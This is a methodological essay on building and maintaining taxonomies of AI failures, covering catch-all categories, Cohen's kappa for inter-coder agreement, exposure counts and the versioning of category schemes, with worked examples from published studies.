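A taxonomy should have three separate labels for events that can't be assigned to a category. "Unknown" is for failures whose cause nobody knows, "other" is for failures whose cause is known but fits none of the categories, and "out of scope" is for events that don't belong in the collection. Better logs can reduce the number of failures labelled "unknown", but only adding a category can reduce the number labelled "other".

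*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) shows why the third matters. It compares experts' ranking of security risks with 6,639 recorded incidents, which three language models sorted into 20 categories or marked as out of scope. A biased hiring tool does harm but isn't a security flaw in a language model, so putting it in the nearest security category would distort the count. About 95% of the incidents came from software vulnerability databases, so any overall count mostly reflects what people report to them.

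A growing "other" category is one of the few direct signs of a new kind of failure. Suppose a company used MAST to classify the failures of agents that deal with other companies' agents, and some of its agents leaked secrets. The leaks would accumulate in an "other" category, where someone might notice them, but the results would look complete if the company forced each leak into the closest of MAST's 14 modes.

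The drawback of an "other" category is that somebody has to reread the failures in it regularly, perhaps whenever it becomes larger than the smallest named category. Coders may also choose "other" to avoid a difficult decision, so its growth can mean that the definitions are unclear, not that new kinds of failure are appearing.

#### Measure agreement between coders

If two people would put the same failure in different categories, a change in the shares may come from a change of staff. The percentage of cases on which they agree is a poor measure of this, because two coders who nearly always choose the same common category will agree often even if they aren't paying attention. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

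κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement that chance would produce, given how often each coder uses each category.

In *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), two reviewers independently accepted or rejected each of 500 diagrams showing how faults had spread through a system. One accepted 96.8% and the other 96.6%, and they agreed on 97.4%. Those rates imply the following counts.

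| | Second reviewer accepts | Second reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer accepts | 477 | 7 |
| First reviewer rejects | 6 | 10 |

By chance, both reviewers would accept 0.968 × 0.966 = 93.5% of the diagrams and both would reject 0.032 × 0.034 = 0.1%, so pₑ is about 0.936. Then κ = (0.974 − 0.936) / (1 − 0.936), or 0.59. The reviewers agreed on 97.4% of the diagrams, but of the 23 that at least one of them rejected, both rejected only 10.

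*Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) reports nearly the same κ, 0.588, for two annotators who agreed on only 213 of 300 failures, or 71%. They had six categories and used them more evenly, so they would have agreed on only about 30% by chance.

The disagreements that matter most here are about new causes. Because new causes are rare at first, even κ can be high when coders disagree about them. If 30 of 1,000 failures belong to a new category, two coders could disagree about all 30 and still agree on 97% of the total. Agreement should therefore be calculated for each category as well as overall.

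Practice and clear definitions improve agreement between coders. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), a study of failures in multi-step work by AI agents, agreement started at a κ of about 0.3 to 0.4, mostly because the boundaries between categories were ambiguous, and later reached 0.61 to 0.79. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) reports agreement above 0.92 on 705 user-reported problems with open models, despite using 60 detailed categories. Its coders first practised on 50 problems and wrote a guide with examples of borderline cases. Many of the categories were also technical faults, which are probably easier to identify than an agent's mistakes.

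Small samples make κ unreliable. Ranganathan and colleagues relabelled 31 of their 156 Microsoft incidents and got a κ of 0.89, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.75 to 1. If the sample had the same mix of categories as the full set, a κ of 0.89 corresponds to agreement on 29 of the 31 incidents. One more disagreement would have reduced κ to about 0.83.

Using a second coder mainly requires that person's time. In the study of incidents involving children, more than one coder classified a random sample of 150 incidents. If each incident took half an hour, every extra coder would need 75 hours.

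Language models can do some of this work, but the results vary. Cemri and colleagues' automatic coder reached a κ of 0.77 with human experts. In *ATBench*, the best model chose the right failure mode only 16.5% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the students. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that different models disagreed about the causes of the same failures even when given identical definitions. In *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026), a panel of four different models reached a κ of 0.68 with expert labels, and a panel of four copies of one model reached 0.63. A company that uses a model as a coder needs to test the model against people on the company's own categories, and repeat the test whenever it changes the model, because a change in how failures are coded could look like a change in the failures.

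#### Record exposure

A failure rate requires a count of changes, tasks or hours of operation, which public collections of failures can't supply. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which describes a new collection of failures by AI agents, cites NASA's long-running system of voluntary reports on aviation safety. NASA warns that those reports can't show how often something happens or give a stable trend. The new registry requires each record to identify the mechanism by which the agent failed. This helps with prevention but doesn't supply the missing count.

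Researchers can't tell whether a behaviour is more common in failed runs unless they label some successful runs too. *Ask Your Advisor*, like many studies of agents, labelled only failed runs. Suppose agents repeat a step unnecessarily in 30% of failed runs. If they also do so in 30% of successful runs, the repetition probably isn't causing the failures.

Exposure should also include how much freedom the agent had. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* treats failures where the user could have intervened as different in kind from those where the user couldn't. If a company stops asking users to approve each action, failures may increase even though the model is the same. A record of tasks at each level of freedom would show that the agent's freedom had changed.

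Companies can usually count their agents' tasks automatically, with little effort. Publishing counts of tasks and failures is a bigger problem for them, because competitors would learn how much customers use a product and how often it goes wrong. A regulator or an outside auditor could receive the counts in confidence and publish only rates.

#### Keep versions, and map old categories to new ones

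Any scheme for classifying AI failures will need new categories, and each revision can create a false trend. The earlier version of MAST attributed 41.77% of failures to "specification issues". Later users of MAST call the corresponding group "system design", while *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still quotes the old name and percentage. Someone comparing the two names might think one cause had replaced another. The conflicting figures for Tandem probably arose in a similar way.

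Adding a category often means splitting an old one. Microsoft's first list included agents that an attacker had compromised. The second adds *goal hijacking*, in which an attacker redirects an agent's goal without fully taking over the agent. Suppose a company had filed 100 incidents under the old category. To estimate how many were goal hijacking, its staff could recode a random 50 under the new rules. If 20 of those were goal hijacking, about 40 of the original 100 would be, give or take 10. Without this check, the company's records would show no goal hijacking before Microsoft published the new list, even if it had already been happening.

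Different groups can similarly adapt the general framework in CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* for their own purposes. Each group documents its changes so that others can trace its categories back to the original and compare them.

Even careful researchers can miss a change in what a category covers. When IBM's researchers expanded their list of defect types from five to eight, they wrote that some types, including assignment, had stayed the same. But the new list dropped *initialization*, the type for mistakes in setting starting values, and its description of assignment includes those mistakes. If programmers classified them as assignment, that type's share would have risen even though programmers were making the same mistakes as before.

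Recoding old failures takes time, and sometimes the original evidence no longer exists. Companies can reduce both problems by keeping the logs and written account of each failure, not just its label, and by changing the categories on fixed dates instead of whenever a coder wants a new one. Pittaras and McGregor instead let GMF coders add tags at any time. Coders can therefore respond quickly to new kinds of failure, but an old incident may lack a tag only because the tag didn't exist when the incident was coded.
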